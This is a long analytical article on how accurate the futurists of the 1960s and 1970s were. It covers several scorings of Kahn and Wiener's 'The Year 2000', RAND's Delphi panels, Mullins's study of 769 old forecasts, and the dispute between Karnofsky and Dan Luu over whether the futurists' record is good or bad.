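# How accurate were the futurists of the 1960s and 1970s?

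## "The Year 2000": one hundred forecasts from 1967 and their scoring

Futurology, the organised study of what the coming decades may bring, became a profession in the 1960s. Its practitioners worked in think tanks, on academic commissions and in government, and many chose the year 2000 as their target date. Over the 1960s and 1970s they published hundreds of forecasts, and the dates for most of these have now passed. Since 2002, several people have scored these forecasts as right or wrong. They judged from about 16% to about 50% correct, depending on which forecasts they picked and how they scored them. People now also cite these figures in arguments about when advanced AI will arrive, as evidence of how far ahead anyone can predict.

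### The book and its lists

By the mid-1960s, several groups were studying the future. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences created a thirty-member Commission on the Year 2000 in October 1965, chaired by the sociologist Daniel Bell. In Paris, Bertrand de Jouvenel directed a project called Futuribles, and in Britain, Michael Young and Mark Abrams led a Committee on the Next Thirty Years. Newspapers and lecturers also took up the theme. Bell gave examples in *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), a special issue of the academy's journal, *Daedalus*. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, had promised housewives a box-shaped robot maid with one large eye, and the media theorist Marshall McLuhan expected hovercraft to make the wheel obsolete.

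Bell thought this sort of forecasting trivialized the subject. He wrote that no reliable method of forecasting existed, "even in technology", and that the serious work was to set out alternatives from which a society could choose. The commission still needed a list of likely and possible developments as a starting point, and it asked one of its members, Herman Kahn, to compile it.

Kahn made his name as a nuclear strategist at RAND, the US Air Force's research organisation, where his briefings were a great success with the military, according to the Hudson Institute. Kahn founded that institute with others in 1961 as a "high-class RAND", and it soon employed at least 80 people. In the mid-1960s he turned much of his attention from war to the long-term future. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener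 then turned five years of Hudson work into a book, *The Year 2000: A Framework for Speculation on the Next Thirty-Three Years* (1967). Kahn's biographer B. Bruce-Briggs later called the book "the fundamental text" of futurology.

Most of the book consists of scenarios, which are hard to mark right or wrong, but three tables are easier to score. One lists a hundred technical innovations "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". Another lists 25 "less likely but important possibilities". The last lists ten "radical possibilities", none of which Kahn and Wiener expected by 2000, or perhaps ever. Nearly all the later scoring covers the hundred "very likely" innovations.

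The *horizon* of a forecast is the number of years between when it is made and the date it is about, here 33 years. The *hit rate* is the share of scored forecasts that the scorer judges correct, so 45 hits among the hundred innovations make a hit rate of 45%. Judging Kahn and Wiener by that rate also requires knowing how confident they were. It would be respectable if they gave every item an even chance, but bad if they felt sure of them all. *Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and results. If a forecaster is well calibrated, forecasts given a 90% chance should come true nine times in ten.

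Anyone can also get a high hit rate by listing safe bets, so it helps to compare forecasts against a *baseline*, a simple rival method such as extending a trend or polling educated people. Kahn and Wiener knew the idea and wrote in the book that, without strong signs to the contrary, the best single weather forecast is that today's conditions will continue tomorrow.

### Albright's eight judges

Richard Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, put the hundred innovations before a panel of eight experts from industry and universities, with experience across a range of sciences. Each judge worked independently and gave every forecast a mark:

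1. "Bingo": a truly remarkable prediction that has materialised.
2. "Okay": a good prediction that has materialised.
3. "Not Yet": it might still happen but has not.
4. "Oops": just wrong.
5. "What?": as in "What were they thinking?"

Albright averaged the eight marks and counted a forecast as correct if the average was 2 or lower. About 45% of the hundred passed.

This rule is stricter than it looks. If seven judges give a forecast a 2 and the eighth gives it a 3, the average is 2.125 and the forecast fails, although seven of the eight think it came true. A forecast that one judge doubts can pass only if another gives it a "Bingo", which is a mark for being remarkable rather than for coming true. A majority vote could well have produced a figure above 45%. Muehlhauser also notes that marks on a ranked scale should not really be averaged, but guesses that this makes little difference to the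 overall result. He did not have the individual marks to check.

The judges gave their best ratings to cheap high-capacity communication for homes and businesses ("perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes"), pervasive business use of computers, direct satellite broadcasts to home receivers, and multiple applications for lasers. They gave their worst ratings to human hibernation for months or years, hibernation for hours or days, the use of nuclear explosives for excavation and mining, and inexpensive, reasonably effective ground-based defence against ballistic missiles.

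Some of the eight judges thought many more of the forecasts had come true than other judges did, and the amount of disagreement varied by forecast. Satellite broadcasts to the home left little room for dispute. The panel split on "New techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills" because almost any decade brings some new way to exercise. The 45% figure therefore depends partly on how the judges interpreted loose wording.

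Accuracy also varied by field. Albright sorted the innovations into nine fields, which the Bell Labs abstract of *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) lists as computers and communication, aerospace, defence, materials, lifestyle, the environment, health and humans, transport and infrastructure, and agriculture and biotechnology. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with 50% or less in each of the other eight fields. If, for example, a fifth of the hundred forecasts were in computers and communication, the hit rate for the rest would be about 36%.

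Albright attributes the gap to trends already visible in 1967. The components of computers and communication systems were steadily becoming more capable and cheaper. Lower costs let more people experiment and learn, and their contributions kept the improvement going. He advises later forecasters to look for technologies with this pattern.

The economist John Kay had noticed the same split a few years earlier, in *The future is not what it used to be*, after finding a 1967 article by Kahn and Wiener with much of the same material. Kahn and Wiener had correctly predicted real-time banking, fax machines and pocket telephones, but they had also expected personal flying platforms, giant supersonic jets, undersea colonies, programmed dreams and artificial moons to light cities.

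Kay's account of the misses, however, makes Albright's explanation harder to apply. Kay argues that someone in 1966 who projected the historic pace of change in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than occurred. People usually crossed the Atlantic by ocean liner in 1939 and by jet in about six hours in 1969, and the journey was essentially the same thirty years later. Extending the trend worked in electronics but failed in aviation, and a forecaster in 1967 would have had to know which trend would continue for another three decades. Albright could answer that the difference is falling cost, since supersonic flight never became cheap. That may be right, but he drew the lesson from one successful field when he already knew the outcome.

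Even in computing, where the forecasts did well, the list left out the personal computer. Kahn and Wiener expected people to use terminals attached to a huge central computer, as Kay points out, and did not foresee that processing would become cheap enough for everyone to own a machine. Bell made the same assumption in Daedalus, where he described tens of thousands of terminals in homes and offices connected to giant central computers. A hit rate does not count such omissions because it covers only the forecasts on the list.

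### How sure were Kahn and Wiener?

A hit rate of 45% is poor only if Kahn and Wiener expected a much higher one, and a passage just before their list suggests they did. They wrote that for each innovation one could find a responsible opinion that there was "a great likelihood" of its arriving before 2000, and usually long before. They said they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates."

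Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they thought 90 to 95 of the hundred would come true. If so, they were unusually overconfident. For comparison, he cites a review of calibration experiments up to 1980, in which untrained people answered general knowledge questions of medium or high difficulty. When they said they were 90% sure, they were right 70 to 80% of the time.

He also considers a weaker reading. In 90 to 95% of cases, the authors may have agreed only that the innovation had "a great likelihood", which could mean roughly 65 to 90%. This reading fits the grammar of the sentence fairly well. It also fits the list, because it is hard to believe that anyone was nearly certain of human hibernation. On this reading, they should have expected between 59 and 86 hits from the items they agreed with. They would still have been overconfident, but less grossly.

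Muehlhauser favors the stronger reading because of the list of 25 "less likely" possibilities, which Kahn and Wiener described as "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". Even money means odds of 1 to 1, so a factor of five either way gives odds from 1 to 5 up to 5 to 1, or probabilities from about 17% to 83%. If every "very likely" innovation was more probable than every "less likely" possibility, then each of the hundred had to be above 83%, and 65% would probably be too low for a great likelihood.

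The argument is clever, but it relies heavily on the exact wording. Kahn and Wiener called the 25 possibilities "substantially less likely", which can be true of the group without being true of each pair of items. The least likely of the hundred could still be less likely than the most likely of the 25. "Give or take a factor of five" also sounds more like a rough estimate than a strict limit. And they described the hundred inconsistently, as "very likely" in the title of the table and "probable" in the text leading up to it. They would probably have given the typical item a probability of around 80 or 90%, with a good deal of variation between items.

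The *Brier score* turns overconfidence into a number. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast given 90% costs (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 when it comes true and (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81 when it does not. With 45 hits and 55 misses the score is

(45 × 0.01 + 55 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.45.

Someone who gave every forecast a 50% chance would score 0.25 whatever happened. A sceptic who gave each of the hundred innovations a 10% chance would have scored 0.37, which also beats Kahn's score if he was 90% sure. If he was only 65% sure, the bottom of Muehlhauser's range, his score is 0.29, still worse than 0.25. Fewer than half the items came true, so any uniform confidence above 50% would have scored worse than 0.25. The size of the gap is therefore more informative than the fact that there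 is one, and at 90% the gap is large.

Kahn and Wiener said that they were not forecasting, although all this assumes that they were. They called their book a "framework for speculation", not an attempt to "predict" any particular aspect of the future. They thought that looking more than five or ten years ahead usually brought so much uncertainty that one could hardly base policy on the result. Bell wrote in his introduction that the volume was not an exercise in prophecy. In one of the commission's discussions, printed in Daedalus, Kahn also remarked that someone who describes the future wrongly bears less responsibility than someone who has recommended a policy.

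The disclaimer holds for the scenarios. Kahn and Wiener built many of them as "surprise-free projections", careful extensions of current trends that assume nothing startling happens. They acknowledged that such a projection could be the most likely of a thousand possible futures and still have a probability well below one in a hundred, so nobody can fairly mark it wrong for failing to come true.

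Muehlhauser applies the disclaimer only to the big-picture scenarios and treats the lists' concrete statements about technology as predictions, though he grants that he may have misread Kahn and Wiener's intent. The text gives good support for reading the lists as forecasts. Kahn and Wiener headed a table "very likely", and they explained elsewhere in the book that when they gave a range for a quantity, they meant that they would bet on it, at odds of two to one, five to one or even twenty to one, depending on the case.

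So they were overconfident on either reading, and only the degree is in doubt. Getting 45% right might still be a decent performance, and Holden Karnofsky, who joined the debate later, judges the figure less harshly than Muehlhauser does. Nobody in 1967 asked other informed people how likely they thought each of the hundred innovations was. Without that baseline, as Muehlhauser points out, it is impossible to tell which correct forecasts took foresight and which would have seemed obvious to any engineer at the time.

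### Other scorers, other results

The futurist Andy Hines, who runs the graduate programme in foresight at the University of Houston, found Albright's result disappointing. By his own count, he and his colleagues had been right about 67% of the time in their forecasts. He scored the same hundred innovations as strictly as he could and found that 49% had clearly occurred by the turn of the century. He did not count another 25% that were close.

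Rantanen (2007), a Finnish engineer and science journalist, judged that about 20 of the hundred forecasts had come true. The other 80 either had not happened or had an unclear outcome. The laser forecast shows how assessments of the same list can reach such different totals. Albright's judges put "multiple applications" for lasers among the four best forecasts on the list. Rantanen counted it among the 80 because people use lasers, but less than Kahn and Wiener had predicted. The forecast lists about eight uses, from measuring and welding to power transmission, so the verdict depends on whether a judge requires several of them or all of them to have come about.

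The effect on the verdict is considerable. The Brier scores below assume that Kahn and Wiener were 90% sure of every item.

| Scorer of the hundred innovations | Hit rate | Brier score at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rantanen | about 20% | 0.65 |
| Albright, eight judges | about 45% | 0.45 |
| Hines | 49% | 0.42 |
| Hines, near misses included | 74% | 0.22 |

The result depends most on how near misses are scored, meaning forecasts that came partly true or came true at the wrong date. If all of them count as correct, Kahn and Wiener do slightly better than a coin-tosser, though they remain overconfident. That is generous, since the date was part of the forecast. Without that allowance, the strictest and most lenient scorers still differ by a factor of more than two on the same hundred forecasts. Albright's 45% deserves the most weight because eight people marked the forecasts independently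 under a stated rule, whereas Hines and Rantanen each worked alone and Rantanen gave reasons for only a few items.

Carie Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, counted 12 of 32 statements from the book as correct, or 37.5%. The 32 statements include forecasts of population, the labour force and middle-class incomes in the year 2000, so the 37.5% can't be used to check other scores of the hundred innovations. One income forecast put the American lower middle class between about $54,700 and $109,300 a year, far more than such families turned out to earn.

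## RAND's expert panels and the large studies of old forecasts

Kahn and Wiener compiled their list of innovations themselves. Three years before their book appeared, RAND's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) collected forecasts for the next fifty years from a larger group of people. It used the Delphi technique, which RAND researchers had been developing since the late 1940s. In a *Delphi study*, experts answer a questionnaire in repeated rounds, and before each new round they see a summary of everyone's answers and may revise their own. The study became a classic of the field, but decades later its forecasts had one of the lowest hit rates in a large check of old forecasts.

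### How the RAND study worked

Gordon and Helmer set up six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire, including 42 RAND staff or consultants. Each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart, with 14 or 15 replies in a typical round. The panels never met to discuss their answers. Gordon and Helmer wanted to keep experts from following a persuasive speaker or defending a view just because they had stated it in public.

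In the first round, Gordon and Helmer asked the science panel for inventions and breakthroughs that were urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. They condensed the replies into 49 items. In the second round, each expert spread probabilities for each item over a series of time periods. Gordon and Helmer used these to work out the year by which each expert gave the item a 50% chance of having happened. The panel's forecast was the median of these years. Gordon and Helmer also reported the quartiles, the dates that enclose the middle half of the answers. For reliable weather forecasts, the median was 1975 and the quartiles were 1972 and 1988.

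The experts agreed fairly well on ten items, including the weather forecasts, and in the third round Gordon and Helmer only asked whether anyone objected. They chose 17 of the other 39 items for further work and asked experts who disagreed with the majority for their reasons. In the fourth round the panel read some of those reasons and gave new dates. Two of the items moved as follows:

| Item | Round 2: median (quartiles) | Round 3 | Round 4 |
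|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical control of heredity | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1990–2010) |
| Drugs that change personality | 2050 (1984–2050) | 2000 (1980–2033) | 1983 (1980–2000) |

The forecast for personality drugs moved by 67 years in about four months. Gordon and Helmer had made the wording more precise between rounds, so the experts were partly answering a different question. Across all the repeated questions, the gap between the quartiles typically shrank to about five-eighths of its original size. The experts' forecasts moved closer together mostly because they learned what other experts thought, which is weak evidence that the new dates were better.

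Gordon and Helmer combined the medians into descriptions of the world in 1984 and 2000. They predicted that by 1984 there would be a permanent base on the Moon, astronauts would have flown past Mars and Venus, and automatic translation and organ transplants would be in common use. By 2000 people would have landed on Mars, fusion would supply energy, and a universal language would have evolved through automated communication. They expected 5.1 billion people in 2000, about a billion too few. The panels did better on a global satellite communication system, which they expected by 1968, and on direct links from shops to banks for checking credit.

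Many of the forecasts are hard to score. Gordon and Helmer admitted that "perhaps even a majority" of their questions were ambiguous, and that they had sometimes asked for an exact date for something that could only come gradually. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) gives the example of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Mullins found other forecasts of things that seemed to exist already. One was a light rocket weapon for soldiers by 1984, but the bazooka dates from 1942.

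Both examples come from the summary pictures, however, and the panels had been more specific. The automation panel forecast a machine that could understand standard IQ tests and score above 150, with a median date of 1990. The weapons panel meant a cheap weapon firing silent plastic projectiles lit with a match, not a bazooka. But the science panel's "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases" is no clearer in the full list. It could mean a universal vaccine or just a wide range of vaccines, and vaccines against individual diseases had existed for decades.

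### Early doubts about Delphi

Ten years later RAND published a harsh review of its own technique, *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974). Sackman examined about 150 Delphi studies and compared the method with professional standards for psychological tests and questionnaires. Sackman concluded that the method was unreliable and unvalidated, and that companies and governments should stop using it until experiments supported it.

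One objection to Delphi was that once experts know how the others have answered, their judgements are no longer independent, so a narrow range of answers in the last round may reflect group pressure. Sackman also doubted that the choice of experts mattered much. In one study of home communication services, forecasts by housewives and experts showed no consistent statistical difference.

The evidence that Delphi worked was thin. In *The Delphi Method* (1969), Dalkey reported a large set of RAND experiments from 1968 on how well the procedure forms group judgements. Sackman objected that these tests used almanac questions, such as the population of a city, and that success with recorded facts is little evidence of success in forecasting complex events decades away. Joseph Martino was comparing early Delphi forecasts with outcomes, but he was using pooled opinion to decide what the outcomes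 were. Albright's check of Kahn and Wiener also relies on averaged opinion, although his judges were not scoring their own forecasts.

Sackman had criticised the method without checking how often its forecasts came true, and in 1974 most of the dates forecast in 1964 were still in the future. He conceded that the unreliability of most Delphi results was "suggested, but not proven". Gordon and Helmer had already argued that less systematic ways of using expert opinion suffer from the same faults, usually more severely. That is a fair reason to prefer Delphi to a committee meeting, but it does not show that the forecasts were accurate.

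### Sixteen documents scored by one rule

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, commissioned Mullins's study because it wanted to know how far to trust long-range forecasts when choosing what to fund. Mullins and colleagues at the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology extracted 769 forecasts with horizons of ten years or more from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. They judged 761 of these clear enough to assess and could check the outcomes of 435. They counted 152 of those 435, or 35%, as correct.

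The documents included *The Year 2000*, two NASA studies of space technology, United Nations projections of population and the world economy, and the first report of the UN's climate panel, the IPCC. Others covered energy, the environment and the prospects of the industrial countries. These eleven each supplied at least 15 verified forecasts:

| Document | Main method | Correct / verified | Hit rate |
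|---|---|---|---|
| NASA, *Outlook for Space* | Quantitative trends | 19 / 28 | 68% |
| UN urban and rural population | Quantitative trends | 17 / 40 | 43% |
| NASA, *A Forecast of Space Technology* | Qualitative trends | 15 / 37 | 41% |
| UN world economy to 2000 | Models | 15 / 38 | 39% |
| Kahn and Wiener, *The Year 2000* | Scenarios | 12 / 32 | 38% |
| *The Global 2000 Report* | Models | 18 / 49 | 37% |
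| *Energy: Global Prospects* | Scenarios | 5 / 15 | 33% |
| *The Future of the World Economy* | Models | 4 / 16 | 25% |
| OECD, *Facing the Future* | Scenarios | 19 / 76 | 25% |
| RAND, Gordon and Helmer | Expert judgement | 11 / 61 | 18% |
| IPCC, first report | Source analysis and scenarios | 4 / 15 | 27% |

Mullins gives a hit rate of 16.4% for the RAND report, which would fit 10 hits out of 61, but 11 out of 61 is 18.0%. Mullins gives a rate of 6.7% for the IPCC, which would fit one hit rather than four. The other five documents each had between one and ten verified forecasts. A study of American agriculture got all seven right, and two reports for the Club of Rome, including *The Limits to Growth*, each got two out of three.

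Among the larger groups of forecasts by method, those made with quantitative trend analysis were correct most often, at 48%, followed by qualitative trend analysis at 41%, models at 38%, scenarios at 30% and expert judgement at 16%. By subject, forecasts of population and natural resources were correct most often, at about 40%, followed by technology at 37%, energy and the environment at around 30%, and the economy at 19%. The time horizon seemed to make no difference, with 34% correct at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that.

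### Problems with the hit rates

For a forecast with a single date, Mullins allowed an error of 30% of the horizon in either direction. A forecast made in 1964 for the year 2000 has a horizon of 36 years, so the event had to come within 10.8 years of 2000, or between about 1989 and 2011. An event that came before this range counted as a failure. This rule is reasonable for forecasts of conditions in 2000. Two of Kahn and Wiener's labour force forecasts, for example, failed because what they predicted for that year had already happened by 1969. The rule is harsh on forecasts of inventions, since a device that arrived in 1985 gets the same mark as one that never arrived.

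The rule also treats RAND's dates as firm predictions. Gordon and Helmer defined them as the years by which an event had an even chance of happening, and Mullins's own rules exclude forecasts with a stated chance of 40 to 60%. Three of the panels also gave years by which they were 90% sure an event would happen, typically 1.8 times as far ahead as the even-chance years. At that ratio, an event with an even chance by 2000 would have had a 90% chance by about 2029. If the probabilities follow a lognormal curve (a bell curve on a logarithmic time scale) through those two points, even perfectly calibrated panels would have scored only about 50%, because about half the events would fall outside Mullins's window.

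The panels scored far lower, mostly because they predicted events that still hadn't happened by 2018, when Mullins finished checking, and less because of the window. On the same curve, at least four-fifths of the events forecast for 2000 or earlier should have happened by then, but only 22 of the 61 expert-judgement forecasts had come true at any date.

Mullins concluded that trend analysis is more accurate than expert opinion, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. Although a gap as large as 48% against 16% would be very unlikely by chance, 60 of the 61 expert-judgement forecasts came from the RAND report, so the effect of the method can't be separated from the effect of the document. All the qualitative trend forecasts came from one NASA study. The quantitative ones came from three documents with hit rates of 68%, 43% and 20%, a wider spread than the gap between the main methods. The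 subjects also differed, with the UN projecting urban populations while RAND asked about artificial life and the control of gravity.

The flat result across horizons is also misleading, because the window for a correct forecast grows with the horizon, from three years either way for a ten-year forecast to nine for a thirty-year one. Mullins models a random guess by assuming that the event happens at some point in a 59-year span, with all years equally likely. Such a guess would be right 12% of the time at a horizon of ten years and 32% of the time at thirty. The ten-year forecasts did almost three times as well as chance on this model, while those beyond twenty years did only slightly better than chance. The model is crude, since many of the events never happened, and Muehlhauser does not find it convincing, but the longer forecasts were still allowed a wider margin of error.

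Averaged over all horizons, the random guess scores 21%. With a few outliers removed, expert judgement scored 17%, so Mullins's conclusion that every method beat the random guess does not follow for the experts. Their score was not significantly worse than chance in the main test, but it was at the 5% level in a second version in the appendix, which counts 9 hits out of 61.

Mullins also concluded that long-range forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late. That calculation covers 236 forecasts of events that had happened. It leaves out 187 forecasts of events that had not happened, and most of those forecasts presumably gave dates that were too early.

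Mullins's team did not verify 43% of the assessable forecasts because it lacked time or good information. If all of these were wrong, the overall hit rate would be 20%, and if all were right, it would be 63%. Neither extreme is likely, but forecasts that are easy to check against official statistics may well be more or less accurate than the rest.

### Why Muehlhauser learned so little

Muehlhauser, who had commissioned the study for Open Philanthropy, concluded that it and others like it were difficult to learn from. He gave seven reasons:

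1. Many forecasts are too vague to judge. The RAND panel expected "reliable" weather forecasts without saying how accurate they had to be.
2. Some precise forecasts are still hard to check. One from 1967 put the number of Americans aged 14 or over in 2000 at about 232 million. Mullins's two sources disagreed, and one of them counted from age 15.
3. Forecasters rarely put a number on their confidence, and use words such as "possibly" or "likely" instead.
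4. There is usually no baseline to expose easy forecasts, such as "in 10 years, world population will be larger than 5 billion".
5. Forecasters often had little incentive to be accurate. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the best-known studies ever went back to check them.
6. The studies cannot show what made some forecasts better, because nobody assigned the methods at random. Mullins's comparison of trends with expert judgement has this problem.
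7. Past exercises may not resemble the forecasts one wants to make. In research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, experts answered carefully worded questions, such as whether a party would keep its majority two elections later. Grantmakers write vaguer questions, and write them quickly.

The third reason applies less to RAND than to most other forecasters, since Gordon and Helmer collected dates for two levels of confidence. Scorers could use these dates to test the panels' calibration item by item, which would be more informative than another hit rate, though the items' vague wording would still be a problem.

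### Results from other collections

Mullins's firm had earlier analysed about 300 technology forecasts for the US Defense Department, and Fye and colleagues published the work in 2013. In that study, forecasts more than ten years ahead were less accurate than shorter ones, and quantitative methods again did best. Mullins's later study had no forecasts under ten years, so it could not have shown the same drop in accuracy.

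Military forecasts from the 1990s for the year 2020 look much better. For *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (2018), Kott and Perconti had experts rate them and found an average accuracy of 0.76. Forecasts about information technology did significantly better than those about physical effects, much as Albright had found for computing. The 0.76 is an average rating, so it doesn't mean that 76% of the forecasts came true. They also report that 89% of the forecasts named directions of research that had materialised or remained promising, but a technology can remain promising for decades without arriving.

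Energy forecasts are evidence against preferring trend extrapolation as a general rule. In 1972 the US Department of the Interior assumed that energy use would keep growing by 3.6% a year, as it had for two decades, and forecast 201 exajoules for 2000, but actual use was 105. According to Berkeley Lab, two of whose researchers helped review these forecasts in 2002, actual use was at the very bottom of the range that forecasters in the 1970s had projected. The forecasters had not expected the economy to respond to the oil shocks by using energy more efficiently, and they had understated their uncertainty.

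Tetlock's research avoids many of the faults on Muehlhauser's list. He asked experts for probabilities on precisely worded political and economic questions, with horizons from one year to 25. His first results, published in 2005, mostly covered horizons of up to five years. Muehlhauser found that they showed a smaller decline in accuracy than he had assumed, though people often cite them as showing that expert accuracy falls to chance within five years. Tetlock has written that there is no evidence of successful forecasts ten years out "beyond the excruciatingly obvious" and the occasional lucky hit. In 2023 he and his colleagues published results for horizons of up to 25 years, on slow-changing matters where forecasters had a better chance of being right. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

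## The dispute over whether the record is good or bad

Muehlhauser found the large studies of old forecasts hard to learn from, so his colleague Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, commissioned a smaller one. It covered predictions by three science fiction writers, few enough for a reader to go through and form an opinion. Karnofsky published the results in June 2022 and thought the record looked "fine". By September the programmer Dan Luu had scored a different group of futurists, found none of them more than 10% accurate, and accused Karnofsky of judging the record too generously.

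### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

*The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) answers a challenge from the economist Tyler Cowen, who had asked how good past thinkers were at predicting the future if one doesn't just pick those who are famous for being right. Karnofsky wanted people who had predicted things somewhat like advances in AI, and had probably given those predictions some thought, but were famous for something else. He vaguely remembered that science fiction had a "Big Three", searched for the phrase and used the names he found: Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein.

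Some readers doubted that this removed the bias. A science fiction writer may become a classic only if their stories don't look silly fifty years later, and Asimov was a well-known commentator on the future as well as a novelist. The worry may be fair for Asimov, but Heinlein's results suggest that fame depended little on accuracy.

The consultancy Arb Research did the work in about eight weeks. It collected 475 files, covering about a third of the three writers' nonfiction, and looked for predictions by pattern-matching and by hand. It left out the fiction, and also any prediction that had nothing to do with technology. Contractors helped to score the rest as unambiguously right, unambiguously wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". The scorers also guessed how difficult each prediction had been at the time:

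1. Common knowledge at the time.
2. The usual view among experts.
3. A guess, but in line with existing trends.
4. Ahead of the trend, or unusually specific.
5. Prescient, because no trend pointed to it.

Most of the predictions had no clear date. Arb generally assigned these the average horizon of the same writer's dated predictions, so a vague hope could be scored as a failed forecast. For example, Clarke wrote around 1960, without setting a deadline, that surgeons would certainly one day operate "a world away from their patients". Arb's data file gives this prediction a target year of 1997 and a score of zero, with the note "Rare and dodgy". In 2001, surgeons in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg, though such operations are still rare.

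Karnofsky kept only predictions with horizons of 30 years or more and left the ambiguous class out of the hit rates:

| Writer | All predictions | Technology only | Difficult (4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

"Technology only" means predictions about what technology would be able to do. The other predictions were about how it would affect the economy or culture, and all three writers were less accurate on those. Their pooled accuracy was 51% for technology and 35% for its effects.

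Oddly, Asimov and Clarke did slightly better on their difficult predictions than on the rest, where they got 42% and 45%. Perhaps they were better at bold predictions, but the scorers also knew the outcomes when they estimated difficulty, and the top rating, "prescient", is hard to give to a prediction that failed. Heinlein's results don't show this pattern, so hindsight can't fully explain it, but the difficulty ratings are weak evidence of skill.

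Some individual predictions are impressive. In 1964 Asimov expected that by 2014 people would use phone screens to study documents and read passages from books, but he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground. Clarke predicted the same year that satellites would let people contact friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where they were, and do business from Tahiti or Bali as easily as from London. In 1960 he had imagined huge factories using fusion power to extract metals from the sea, perhaps before the end of the century. Heinlein correctly thought that by 2000 people would know a lot about how the brain works but not how matter becomes aware of itself. He wrote in one place that there would probably still be no cure for the common cold, and in another that colds, cancer and tooth decay would all be conquered.

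Karnofsky called Asimov's record quite impressive, Clarke's solid but harder to judge, and Heinlein's really bad. He judged the three together to be perhaps "mediocre", but not "hopeless" or "clueless". He did not ask Arb how confident the writers had been, because he considers that a separate question. He thinks people often get 40 to 50% of their interesting predictions right, and look foolish only when they present them as near certainties. Albright's figure of 45% for Kahn and Wiener fits this pattern.

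Arb's own verdict was a little less favorable. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, concludes that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either" and that "maybe" futurism works fine. Karnofsky acknowledges that he had no quantitative benchmark and that "fine" is a judgement call. Muehlhauser had criticized the older studies for the same problem, which the new one did not solve.

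### Luu's futurists

Luu took his sample from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing them himself. He read their predictions strictly as written and did not score statements that something "may" happen, since nothing could prove them wrong. In *Dan Luu: Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, Linch (2022) summarised their track record as "overall quite bad".

Only three of the futurists made enough clear predictions for a meaningful percentage. The inventor Ray Kurzweil got 4 of 59 right, or 7%. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% right in the part of his 1997 book *Visions* that Luu read, and the business speaker Patrick Dixon got 10% right in *Futurewise* (1998). Luu says he graded Dixon generously, but he left out a few borderline predictions by Kurzweil. Including them would give Kurzweil 7 of 62, or 11%.

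All three percentages come mostly from forecasts made in the 1980s and 1990s, so they are not evidence about the futurists of the 1960s and 1970s. Luu's list did include people from that period. He found that none of the forecasts in Jacque Fresco's *Looking Forward* (1969) that had come due were correct, but most of that book is about a later future. Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970) was mostly too vague to score. Luu found that when Toffler was specific, he tended to pick trends that were about to stop. One was the speed of travel, which had risen from 100 miles an hour in the 1880s to 800 by 1958 and 18,000 in orbit. Kay had described Kahn and Wiener making the same mistake about aviation.

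Luu thinks the futurists failed because they applied one or two big ideas to everything and knew too little about the subjects. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that human life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year annually. Luu puts the actual gain at about 0.2 years annually in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up, which is little evidence of how long people can live. Dixon was roughly right that phone lines would get cheaper, but he concluded that homes would have a great many of them by 2005. He also expected mobile phones to spread but did not see that they would make the extra lines pointless.

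For contrast, Luu looked at people whose predictions he remembered as good. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of nine predictions right, and Microsoft's leaders foresaw in the 1990s how the web browser could threaten Windows. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by taking the safe side against people with extreme views. Luu admits that choosing them from memory could bias the comparison.

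Another problem is that Yegge and Microsoft's leaders were forecasting their own industry, mostly five to ten years ahead. They may have done well because they knew it deeply or because the questions were easier. Deep knowledge is clearly not enough, since Microsoft's Steve Ballmer had all the company's information and still said the iPhone had "no chance" of a significant market share. RAND's panels were also full of experts, and they had one of the lowest hit rates in Mullins's study. Luu's explanation fits the errors he describes, but supporting it would require comparing forecasts that look equally far ahead.

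### What Luu found in the Arb data

Luu also went through Arb's scores and disagreed with many of them. Arb marked one passage about computers in professional sport as unambiguously right, but it consists of questions about whether the public would lose interest if results became more predictable and whether people would enjoy seeing low-ranking players beat the computer. No outcome could make these questions false. Luu also objected to giving credit for statements that a visible trend would continue, such as that the consequences of pollution would become more apparent.

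The Clarke file has similar cases. One entry from 1986, about military robots, reads "we should start worrying about a higher level of values". Arb scored it as correct but called it "almost too vague to mean anything". Splitting sentences into separate predictions also affects the count. One sentence about the jobs robots would do by 2019 became at least five predictions, four of them correct, because Arb scored undersea explorers, construction workers, crime fighters and nuclear plant inspectors each on their own.

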